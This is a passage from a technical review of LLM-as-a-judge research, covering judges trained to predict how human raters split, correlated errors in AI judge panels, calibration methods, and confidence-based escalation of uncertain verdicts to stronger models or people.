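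The training algorithm can also undo the scoring rule's incentive. Both teams used versions of GRPO, which samples several answers to the same item and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO then divides each answer's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left this step out to preserve the incentive.

Suppose a pool splits 70/30 for B and the judge samples two reports, 0.6 and 0.8. Both are 0.1 from the true share, so training should favour neither. The report of 0.8 scores 0.06 above the average of the two if the vote is for B and 0.14 below it if the vote is for A. These balance over many votes, since 0.7 × 0.06 equals 0.3 × 0.14. After the division, the difference is 1 in either case, so the report of 0.8 gains 1 on 70% of votes, loses 1 on 30%, and scores higher on average. The same happens with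 any two reports, because the higher one always scores better when the vote is for B. Training would then push the judge towards certainty on every pair with a majority. If Li and colleagues kept the division, their proof that the Brier reward leads to the true share does not cover the training they ran.

### Personas in place of raters

Because few datasets have many labels per item, Li and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than people, cast all of the roughly 110,000 votes, including those in the test set. For each vote, they gave the model one of seven personas at random. These included a "concision champion" who penalizes wordiness, an academic who wants depth and nuance, and an "everyday user", which had four times the weight of any other persona. The experiments show that a small judge can learn to predict how Gemini's votes will split. People's votes may be harder to predict,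 because their reasons needn't follow seven written instructions.

The tests against human labels did not measure whether the judges could predict how people split. On the PandaLM test set, where three experts labelled each of 1,000 pairs, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which here give equal weight to verdicts for A, verdicts for B and ties, were almost level (0.622 and 0.618). The comparison does not include untrained Gemma, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. In another test, judges estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred an older Gemma model to a newer one over 900 prompts. The true figure was 43%, and the judges' estimates ranged from 31% to 74%. The closest, 37%, came from a trained judge. But a win rate is an average, so a judge can estimate it well even if its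 errors on single items are large, because those errors can cancel.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that personas can replace raters. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), four models labelled 825 utterances, using either of two expert personas or none. The labels depended more on the model than on the persona, so ten votes from one model under different personas are not equivalent to votes from ten independent raters. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Zihan Chen (2026) tested four models on two sets of human survey answers. None predicted individual answers better than the strongest simple baseline fitted to human data.

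The errors also don't all go in the same direction. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated and real choices on 78 design tasks and found that the distributions differed significantly on 44% of them. On average, the simulated votes were more evenly spread than the real ones. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), by contrast, concludes that language models' judgments compress human disagreement. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated pool by making every forecast sharper or every forecast flatter.

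### Training on human ratings

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, later published at NeurIPS as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained judges on the votes of real raters. They fine-tuned two small models on SNLI and MNLI, the summary ratings in SummEval, and MT-Bench. The training minimizes the KL divergence between the rater distribution and the judge's label probabilities. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

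| Dataset | KL: untrained | KL: trained on majority labels | KL: trained on shares | Accuracy: trained on majority labels | Accuracy: trained on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Training on the shares of raters' votes barely changed accuracy against the majority label, but it brought the forecasts much closer to those votes. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this improvement.

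Chen and colleagues also give part of the training weight, 20% in their best setting, to the majority label, which makes training more stable. On an item that splits 70/30, the combined target is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%, so the judge learns to overstate the majority slightly. Because the shares come from few raters and may be wrong, they also shift each rater distribution in the direction that most increases the judge's loss, and train on the shifted version. On MT-Bench, training on shares without this shift gave a KL divergence of 0.831, practically the same as the 0.833 from majority labels, probably because many MT-Bench pairs have only one label, which makes the share and the majority label identical. Adding the shift improved the KL divergence to 0.68, perhaps mainly by making the judge less certain overall.

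Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides et al., 2026) describes NAPHA, a calibrator for judges that a developer can only query. NAPHA maps the judge's predicted split to the human one with one of three small networks, chosen by how spread out the prediction is.

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) leave the judge's weights unchanged and instead adjust its hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next. They first used the human ratings of each test item to find the correction to one layer's hidden state that would bring the judge's forecast close to those ratings. Such corrections removed 68% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, and combinations of only eight directions achieved most of that improvement. Because this procedure needs the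 ratings that a judge is supposed to predict, they then used human ratings and proper scoring rules to train a small component that chooses a correction based on the hidden state and the judge's original scores.

They compared this with the other routes on 14 benchmarks from eight groups of datasets, including SummEval, HelpSteer2 and ChaosNLI. The table gives the Qwen2.5-7B results as the mean Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's forecast and the raters' votes. Their version of the distance runs from 0 to 0.83.

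| Method | Access to the judge | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | label probabilities | 0.565 |
| One temperature fitted to raters' shares | label probabilities | 0.476 |
| NAPHA | stated shares | 0.449 |
| NAPHA with label probabilities | label probabilities | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration, the best calibrator | label probabilities | 0.377 |
| Correction inside the judge | hidden states | 0.352 |
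| Fine-tuning in the style of Chen and colleagues | weights | 0.338 |

The correction inside the judge beat every calibrator on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. It scored close to fine-tuning while training about 115,000 parameters instead of 10.1 million. Most of the improvement over the untrained judge, however, requires only the label probabilities and human ratings for a few hundred or thousand items. The fine-tuning score comes from Lyu and colleagues' replication of Chen and colleagues' method, so the original might have done better.

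Some of the remaining distance is noise that no method can remove. If a pool splits 70/30 and three raters label the item, a forecast of exactly 70/30 will still be about 0.19 from their votes on average, because three raters can only split 3–0 or 2–1. Many rating datasets have few raters per item, so 0.352 overstates how far the judge is from the pool.

Lyu and colleagues add that the correction needs human ratings for each criterion, transfers poorly between benchmarks and makes some already accurate forecasts worse. Li and colleagues' approach may also transfer poorly, because a judge that has learned how one pool splits on one kind of question may not predict the split well for another pool or kind of question.

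### Whose split to predict

Li and colleagues define the true share as an average over a population of raters. Someone has to choose that population before training can begin, and no amount of training data can show which choice is right. In their experiment, the persona weights defined the population. If the everyday user prefers A on some pair and the six specialists all prefer B, the share for B is 60% under those weights, but it would be 86% if all seven had equal weight.

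Developers choose whose views human labels represent when they recruit raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommends defining the target population, then recruiting to quotas so that smaller groups are represented. A developer who skips this step may end up representing a population they didn't intend. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that judges without demographic instructions tend to agree with White, college-educated raters. Telling instruction-tuned judges to answer as a member of a particular demographic group had little effect on average. A developer who wants the judge to represent other people probably needs labels from those people.

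An average can also match no individual rater. If half the raters always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones, a 50/50 forecast is correct for the pool but useless for predicting any one person. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict individual raters instead, by showing a model examples of one person's earlier labels, reasoning and behaviour in the labelling interface. It uses 4,200 judgments from 32 raters.

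Even an accurate forecast of the right population's preferences doesn't determine what the developer should reward. Most users may prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, but the developer may want frankness. *JudgeProfile* (2026) argues that a judge's specification should state which qualities take priority and how to trade them off, because a list of preferred answers doesn't settle this.

### Questions with a right answer

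Predicting how raters will vote is a poor goal when most of them are wrong. Suppose 60% of raters choose the wrong solution to a mathematics problem. A judge that predicts this split exactly picks the wrong solution. Training on votes would also discourage a judge from using better knowledge. A judge that put 100% on the right solution would get an expected Brier reward of 0.40, compared with 0.76 for one that predicted the raters' split.

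Li and colleagues treat a question with one right answer as a case where the preference distribution shrinks to a single point. That is true if all the raters know the answer, but on hard questions they often don't. Li and colleagues conclude from a test on JudgeBench, a benchmark with checkable answers in four areas, that training on preferences did not compromise performance on objective tasks. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward scored 46.6% overall, compared with 44.6% for Gemini-1.5-Pro and 50.9% for GPT-4o. Scores can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the benchmark combines verdicts from both orders of the answers. The comparison shows that the trained judges are competent for their size, but the paper gives no JudgeBench score for either model before training, so training could still have lowered their scores by several points. The result also depends on the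 simulated voters, since Gemini-2.5-Flash may make fewer factual mistakes than a human crowd, or different ones.

It is better to train the judge on correct answers than on rater votes. The Brier reward leads a judge to predict the true frequency of whatever labels it learns from, so it works with either. Turtel and colleagues scored their forecasts against actual outcomes, which a separate system determined from later news reports, so popular misconceptions did not affect the reward. A probability of 70% from a model trained this way means a 70% chance of being right.

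Some evaluations keep preference and correctness apart. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers judges of AI-built websites, separates the question of which of two sites people prefer from whether each item on a list of requirements works, is broken or can't be verified. A site can then win on preference and fail on correctness, and the developer sees both results. Someone has to decide in advance which questions have a correct answer. A judge that learns only from votes can't make that distinction, because raters can split 60/40 over a proof just as they can over a poem.

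## Nine AI judges on one panel: whether AI judges disagree where people do

Training a judge to predict how people will split on an item takes labels from many raters, which few projects have. A cheaper substitute is to put the same question to several AI judges, or to one judge several times, and use the split in their answers as the forecast. If seven of nine judges choose A, the forecast is that 78% of people would choose A. This works only if the items that divide models also divide people. Even then, a panel could identify the contested items but misjudge how evenly people split on them.

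### A panel of nine on ChaosNLI

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers each label 1,000 sentence pairs once. The pairs came from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per pair. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the raters' majority label.

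Individual judges made errors on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Their majority vote matched the raters' majority on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two parts of ChaosNLI, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 points on the SNLI pairs and 2.5 points on the story endings.

Voting helps when voters err on different items, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, but independently, and their vote was right about 94% of the time. The real judges tended to err on the same pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

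"Wrong" means only that a judge departed from the majority label. Of those 51 pairs, 36 came from the third of pairs on which raters disagreed most, and on average 35% of raters chose the same answer as the judges. Some of the shared errors are therefore answers that a sizeable minority of people also chose.

### From correlated errors to effective votes

To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli scored each verdict 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then computed the correlation between each pair of judges. The average was 0.391. For example, two judges who each err on 30% of items would both err on 9% of items if their errors were independent, but on 17% with a correlation of 0.391.

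The number of effective votes follows from the variance of an average. If each of k votes has variance σ² and any two have correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. An average of n independent votes has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation φ of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges, n, is 2.18. As the number of judges, k, grows, n approaches 1/φ, here about 2.6, so adding judges with the same correlation would never make the panel equivalent to three independent judges.

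Using judges from different developers did not prevent correlation. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

The drop from nine votes to two overstates how much AI judges differ from people, because nine people also count as fewer than nine votes on this measure. Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random and found 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on the story endings. The draws are independent, but raters all depart from the majority label more often on contested items, and the formula counts that as correlation. The human figures imply correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, against 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the AI judges. Nine people would count as about 5.5 votes on MNLI, so the AI judges' 2.2 is more fairly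 compared with 5.5 than with nine.

### How much of the distance is sampling noise

Effective votes measure errors against a single label. To test whether the panel also disagrees the way people do, Kohli used the total variation distance to compare how the nine judges' votes split with how the 100 human labels split. The average distance was 0.192 on the third of pairs with the least human disagreement, 0.261 on the middle third and 0.345 on the third with the most. Kohli interprets the rise as a sign that the judges agree on one label where people choose different ones.

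The error of nine human votes would also rise with disagreement. When people split evenly between two labels, nine votes can't come closer than 5 to 4, and on average they miss the true share by 0.137. When everyone agrees, they match it exactly. The table compares nine raters drawn at random with a panel that always votes unanimously for the more popular label.

| Split in the pool | Average distance, nine random raters | Distance, nine judges who all pick the popular label |
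|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.077 | 0.10 |
| 70/30 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| 50/50 | 0.137 | 0.50 |

With three labels, nine raters can miss by slightly more, up to about 0.19 on average. Suppose the least contested third of Kohli's pairs resembled 85/15 splits. Nine raters would then miss by about 0.10 on that third and by 0.14 to 0.19 on the most contested third. Sampling noise alone would thus raise their distance by 0.04 to 0.09, compared with the judges' rise of 0.153. Much of the judges' rise may be noise, so a rise is weak evidence of collapse.

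The size of the distance is better evidence. On the most contested pairs it was 0.345, much larger than nine people could produce on average. The judges were also unanimous too often, on 319 of the 1,000 pairs. On 821 of the pairs, no label had the support of 80% of raters, so nine random raters would be unanimous on such a pair less than 14% of the time. Even if they always agreed on the other 179, they would be unanimous on at most about 290 pairs on average.

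A larger panel reduces sampling noise, but the gap remained. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label items from the same three tasks. They measured squared distance, which converts directly to a number of people because the expected squared distance between m independent raters and the pool is proportional to 1/m. The 32 judges came as close to the raters' shares as 2.3 random people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on the story endings. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would match 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

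Choosing the members carefully helped a little. The team started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with less accurate models that duplicated the others less. The new panels came closer to the raters' shares in all eight tests, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

### Texts that divide both people and models

Other evidence is more favorable to panels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 random texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models and the three authors answered the same yes/no question about each text, using the same written rules. One question was whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue.

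The team set aside one person's label for each text and called the text clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven studies where human labels were more reliable, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

This drop shows that people are harder to predict on ambiguous texts, which would be true even for a judge that always picked the most popular answer. To test separately whether models disagree with one another, the team computed the chance that two random draws from the 13 models' labels differ. In the more reliable studies, that chance was 0.075 where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not. With 13 models, 0.250 is close to an 11 to 2 vote. In the other seven studies, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239.

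Disagreement among the models also predicted disagreement among people. For two of the studies, the team picked the ten texts on which models disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most, and sent them to specialists in the subject. The specialists agreed with one another on 93% of the first group and 60% of the second, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difference would be smaller in an ordinary sample, because these texts came from the two extremes.

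In one study, some of the disagreement came from the instructions. After the team wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three people (Krippendorff's α) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the people. A divided panel may therefore be a sign of a vague rule, and fixing that rule may make the pool less divided.

### Finding contested items and measuring the split

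The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Nakamura and colleagues show that models disagree more on texts that people disagree about. Kohli found a weak version of the same tendency, with a rank correlation of 0.30 between the entropy of the panel's votes and the entropy of the raters' labels. ChaosNLI is probably a harder test, because it includes only sentence pairs with narrow votes. A random sample of political texts includes many that everyone reads the same way, and telling those from contested texts is easier than ranking contested texts by how much people disagree.

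Even on the political texts, the models disagreed with each other about as often as people did only where human disagreement was rare. In the seven more reliable studies, any two of the three people disagreed on 12.9% of texts on average, and the published figures imply that two different models disagreed on 11.8%. In the seven less reliable studies, the people disagreed on 24.8% of texts and the models on only 15.4%. Part of this gap may come from slips by the people, who had no training or practice round. On the other hand, the panel included an old, weak model whose mistakes probably added to the disagreement among models.

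A project can therefore use disagreement among the judges to decide which items people should look at, but it shouldn't report the panel's vote shares as the distribution of human ratings. Having people label every item the judges split on can still be expensive. In Kohli's data, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, which contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. Sending all of those pairs to people would catch about 90% of the errors but would mean paying for labels on 68% of the pairs.

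### Consistent judges and narrow scores

In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three AI judges agreed with one another more than three human raters did (α = 0.82 versus 0.69). The judges' average score had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the raters' average. Such a panel can estimate the average human score, but it will underestimate how much people differ.

AI judges can also agree with each other on a basis that people don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined scores for chatbot answers in Indian languages, including one set of 1,182 answers with three human raters each. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.356 between two judges and 0.357 between two raters, but only 0.207 between a judge and a rater. On task quality, which had checkable requirements, the correlation between judge and rater rose to 0.418,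 close to the 0.474 between two raters.

They also measured how much of the scale judges use. On 405 answers to health questions, the standard deviation of the median judge's scores was 0.454 times that of human scores. This ratio compares how much scores vary across answers, which is different from how much judges disagree about a single answer, but a narrow range of scores limits that disagreement too. Two judges that use only the same two neighbouring scores can differ by at most one point, however much people disagree.

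Widening the spread of the judges' scores doesn't fix this. When the team fine-tuned three judges on human labels, the spread rose from 0.32 to 1.07 times that of human scores. The correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, so the judges' scores varied about as much as people's, but mostly not on the same answers.

### The spread of a single judge

Running a panel costs more than running one judge, and a single judge already spreads probability over the possible scores or verdicts. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether this spread is wider where human raters disagree. For 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human vote, they computed the rank correlation between the standard deviation of the votes and that of the judge's distribution. For GPT-4o, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending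 on the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24, except when the model had to name a winner directly, where it was about zero.

The comparisons had about 2.6 votes each, so many divided pools must have looked unanimous, and the true relationship is probably stronger than measured. But the small number of raters can't explain everything, because the correlation also depends on which quality is being scored. In HelpSteer2, the same raters score several qualities of each answer, and GPT-4o's spread correlated with theirs at 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence, but at about zero for complexity and verbosity. A developer who relied on the judge's spread would miss disagreement about length, which was the most common cause of split votes in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues read.

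When GPT-4o picked the better of two RewardBench answers, reasoning before the verdict reduced the verdict's average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.065 to 0.002. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model commits to one line of argument as it writes, so its final probabilities reflect only that line.

A single judge's labels can also vary between runs. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided people and 11% of the others. Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern, but the other four showed no clear difference. Of those four, Mistral 7B changed its label on 15% of the texts that divided people and 12% of the others, and the remaining three almost never changed theirs.

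### Asking the judge for the share

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared repeated sampling with asking the model directly what share of raters would choose a label. They used posts labelled for hate speech or emotion and the answers in HelpSteer2. In 120 matched comparisons, the stated share was closer to the raters' share 92.5% of the time and better at tracking which items divided raters 95% of the time. Ten sampled answers usually predicted the majority label better.

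The prompts explain much of this. When sampling, Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label. A model that estimates that 60% of raters would call a post hateful should answer "hateful" in all ten samples, so its consistency shows how confident it is about the majority label but little about the other 40% of raters.

Reasoning had opposite effects depending on how the model learned to do it. On the most divided items, ordinary chat models that reasoned before stating a share beat the same models without reasoning in 70% of comparisons. This is compatible with the narrowing that Wang and colleagues found, since a model stating a share can weigh several readers' views, whereas a model giving a verdict has to settle on one. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason on problems with checkable answers, beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on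 those items. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model diverged, and in 85% of them the reasoning-trained model concentrated on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them alike, while the ordinary model considered people with different backgrounds.

Stated shares were still poor forecasts on the most divided items. Ni and colleagues chose items where at least a third of raters took the minority side, so a forecast of 50% for every item would miss by at most 0.167. Averaged over model sizes, the models missed by 0.193 to 0.294, depending on the dataset and the prompt, and the best single model in any setting missed by 0.156. A model that recognized these items as contested should have done at least as well as a constant 50%, although that forecast would be useless on ordinary data because it can't tell a contested item from a clear one.

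## Chatbot Arena: escalating when the judge may miss the human label

A project that only needs to decide which verdicts to accept doesn't need to predict how people will split. It can estimate the chance that a verdict will differ from the human label and withhold the verdict if that chance is too high. Jung and colleagues built such a system for judges that compare two answers. The developer sets a target level of agreement with people, such as 80%, and the system accepts as many verdicts as it can while meeting that target. One of their main tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, and the meaning of its results depends on what counts as agreement.

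### How the system sets its cut-off

Because a judge's own probabilities are too high, the system has the judge imitate several raters. The judge sees five comparisons with one person's choices and predicts which answer that person would prefer in a new one. The system repeats this with the choices of four other people, averages the five sets of probabilities, picks the answer with the higher average and uses that average as its confidence. On human-labelled comparisons from AlpacaEval, this cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095.

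Much of that gain did not come from the raters' opinions. When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in the examples with coin flips, the ECE still fell to 0.113, so averaging over varied prompts probably produced most of the gain. The real choices mattered more on a set of summaries, where they gave an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.079 for coin flips.

Setting the cut-off takes a few hundred items with human labels (500 in the Chatbot Arena test). The system starts with a cut-off of 0.999 and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts how many accepted verdicts miss the human label and calculates the highest true miss rate still plausible given that count. It stops when this upper limit exceeds the rate the developer allows. Suppose the developer allows 20% and 200 verdicts pass a cut-off. If 30 of them miss (15%), the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 19%, so the cut-off is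 acceptable. If 36 miss (18%), the limit is about 22%, so the cut-off fails even though the observed rate is below 20%. With this margin, the true miss rate should stay within the allowed rate for at least nine in ten calibration sets, provided that new items resemble the labelled ones.

To save money, the system tries Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, each with its own confidence cut-off. Jung and colleagues call this "escalation", but it only passes items to a stronger model, not to a person. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict, and a project could send those items to people.

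GPT-4 alone matched the human label on 77.8% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, short of the 80% target. The three judges together accepted 77.6% of the comparisons and matched the human label on 80.2% of those, at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. Another configuration accepted 79.1% of them. The accepted verdicts reached the target in 90.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

Stricter targets greatly reduce the share of items the system accepts. At a target of 85%, it accepted 63%. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a different method on 2,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons with four open-weight judges. The method shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averages the probabilities. At a target of 90%, it accepted between 43% and 58% of items, depending on the judge.

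### What the promise covers

When an item has several human labels, Jung and colleagues use the most common one, so on the summaries the guarantee is for agreement with a majority of raters. Chatbot Arena has one vote per comparison, so there the 80% is the chance of matching whichever person happened to vote.

A judge can agree much more with the majority of several people than with any one of them. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored the same 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with the majority of the four, which was higher than the kappa between any two people.

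The Chatbot Arena test also had no ties. Badshah and colleagues leave ties out too, citing Jung and colleagues as precedent. The guarantee therefore covers only comparisons in which the voter picked a winner, but a project team can't know in advance which those will be. On Auto-J, a smaller benchmark that includes ties, GPT-4 matched the human label only 63.2% of the time, and the system could guarantee 80% agreement on just 43% of items. Jung and colleagues suggest that the ties may explain GPT-4's low score.

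Guarantees with the same percentage can also allow very different error rates among accepted verdicts. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, limit wrong verdicts to 10% of all items, including those on which the judge abstains. On a set of social conversations, one of their methods accepted 49.5% of the comparisons and gave wrong verdicts on 9.7% of all comparisons. About one accepted verdict in five was therefore wrong, twice the rate that a 90% guarantee from Jung and colleagues would allow.

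### A perfect judge that still has to abstain

Suppose raters split 95/5 on half the items in a dataset and 60/40 on the other half. A perfect judge, which predicts every split exactly and always picks the more popular answer, would match a random rater on 95% of the clear items and 60% of the contested ones, or 77.5% overall. No judge can do better without information about the individual rater.

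To promise 80%, the judge has to drop some contested items. If it keeps all the clear items and a share f of the contested ones, its agreement is

(0.95 + 0.6f) / (1 + f)

which equals 0.8 when f is 0.75. It drops a quarter of the contested items and keeps 87.5% of the total. Against the majority label of the whole pool, it is always right and drops nothing. The table adds panels of three and five raters and a promise of 90%.

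| Gold label | Perfect judge's agreement on all items | Items kept to promise 80% | Items kept to promise 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 77.5% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Majority of three | 82.0% | 100% | 68% |
| Majority of five | 84.1% | 100% | 73% |
| Majority of the pool | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The items the judge drops all split 60/40, and one more opinion is least informative on such items. If the project sends each one to a single rater, that rater picks the more popular answer 60% of the time, whereas the judge would have picked it every time. Finding the more popular answer with 95% probability takes about 65 raters on a 60/40 item and one on a 95/5 item.

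The people running the project may not notice any of this. If they record the reviewer's vote as the gold label, every escalated item matches its gold label by definition, so reported agreement goes up even though the labels have become less representative of the pool.

When people agree on an item and only the judge is unsure, a single human label helps. But a confidence score that measures only the judge's chance of matching the human label ranks these items alongside those people disagree on.

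### Agreement on the items the system dropped

Jung and colleagues checked whether their system drops the comparisons that people disagree on. They recruited 21 raters online, had three to five of them label each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons, and recorded the share who chose the majority answer. With a target of 90%, that share averaged 81.5% on dropped comparisons and 90.2% on accepted ones, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much the answers differed in length or how many words they shared, so the system doesn't seem to have relied on these features.

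Both percentages overstate agreement, because a few raters always produce a majority. If a pool splits evenly, the majority share averages 75% among three raters and 69% among five. If all the items in each group split alike, the percentages are consistent with pool splits of between 75/25 and 80/20 on the dropped items and about 90/10 on the accepted ones. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a related bias in using a few labels per item to estimate how accurate any model could be.

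A perfect judge would then match a random rater on about 90% of the accepted items, which is the target. On the dropped items it would match at most about 80%, so no judge could have met the target there. The averages fit a system that drops only contested items, but they fit equally well if people found some of the dropped items clear and only the judge was uncertain.

### The case for abstaining where people split

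Some researchers think a model should abstain on contested items even if it can predict the more popular answer. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model should abstain on highly subjective inputs and answer only where people agree enough to make one answer clear.

Their method compares a classifier's probabilities with an estimate of the rater distribution and abstains if the two are far apart. For sentence pairs, they trained the estimator on ChaosNLI. For hate speech, no dataset had more than five labels per item, so they trained a small model of each rater who had labelled more than 2,000 comments.

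If the classifier's forecast and the estimated distribution of rater labels are both 60/40 for a comment, the distance between them is zero, so a score based on distance alone would let the classifier answer, however subjective the comment is. Khurana and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the classifier's forecast to the score, so that the classifier also abstains when it is unsure.

On 312 ChaosNLI pairs, this method let the classifier answer many more pairs than a plain confidence threshold did at the same accuracy: 76% instead of 62% at 80% accuracy, and 36% instead of 8% at 90% accuracy. The two methods were about equal on hate speech from the same sources as the training data. The new method did better on three other hate-speech datasets, although those results are for whichever group of simulated raters worked best on each. All these tests score the classifier's answers against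 a single label, so they can't show whether people are better off when it declines to answer a contested item.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) makes a similar case for sending contested comments to people. If moderators weigh protection from harm against free expression differently, a better model can't resolve the conflict, and someone has to decide which value comes first. Wawer and Chudziak had GPT-5.4-Nano judge 1,000 hate-speech items from five perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting speech, and compared its explanations. Human raters disagreed most on items where the explanations were similar but the verdicts differed. Combining the similarity of explanations with the split in verdicts identified the quarter of items with the most human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in verdicts alone. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge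 that their method can't distinguish disagreement over values from disagreement caused by missing context or careless labelling.

If the conflict really is about values, the best person to ask is whoever writes the platform's policy, because they can settle the question for all comments of that type. If each comment goes to the next available reviewer, reviewers will decide by their own values and might treat similar comments differently.

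### Asking the judge why it is unsure

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases in content moderation by letting the judge answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The judge should choose "inconclusive evidence" when, for example, a transcript is missing or a video frame is unclear, and such items go to senior reviewers. "Inconclusive definition" means the policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself, which prompts the team to revise the policy or retrain the model.

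Bachar and colleagues call uncertainty from missing evidence aleatoric and uncertainty from a gap in the policy epistemic. Lail's usage would reverse many of these labels, because finding the missing transcript removes the uncertainty about the video, while a vague policy can divide reviewers even if the judge predicts the split exactly.

A small second model uses the two flags, the judge's probabilities and its stated confidence to predict whether the judge's answer matches the correct label. If the predicted chance is below a threshold, the item goes to a person. The team tested this on a set of texts from OpenAI and on 1,500 short videos. On the texts, the second model sent 148 of GPT-4o-mini's answers to reviewers, compared with 331 for the best simple measure of confidence. Based on the published costs, each method appears to have caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors. The gains on the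 videos were smaller and varied between judges.

The savings are smaller than the paper claims. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost for GPT-4o-mini on the texts fell from $132 with the simple measure to $38, but their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of an error that a reviewer prevented, then subtracts that cost again. They price the 150 mistakes at $127 and a review at about 64% of a mistake, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. If each saving is counted once, the total is about $122, slightly less than the $127 it costs to trust every answer. For GPT-4o it is about $130, slightly more. At these prices, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong.

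The calculation also assumes that a reviewer always finds the correct label. When reviewers split 60/40 on a comment, a review costs the same but may only replace one defensible answer with another. Sending gaps in the policy to the people who write it avoids this expense, if the judge can identify them. The tests measured whether the judge's flags help predict errors, and removing the flags raised costs for some judges, but the tests didn't measure whether the flagged cases were really gaps.

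### One confidence for two kinds of task

*Calibrating LLM Judges* distinguishes between types of task rather than individual items. It argues that calibration should flag likely errors in tasks with a correct answer and preserve valid diversity in tasks about preference. For example, a judge should signal when its mark for a mathematics solution may be wrong and when either of two poems is a reasonable choice.

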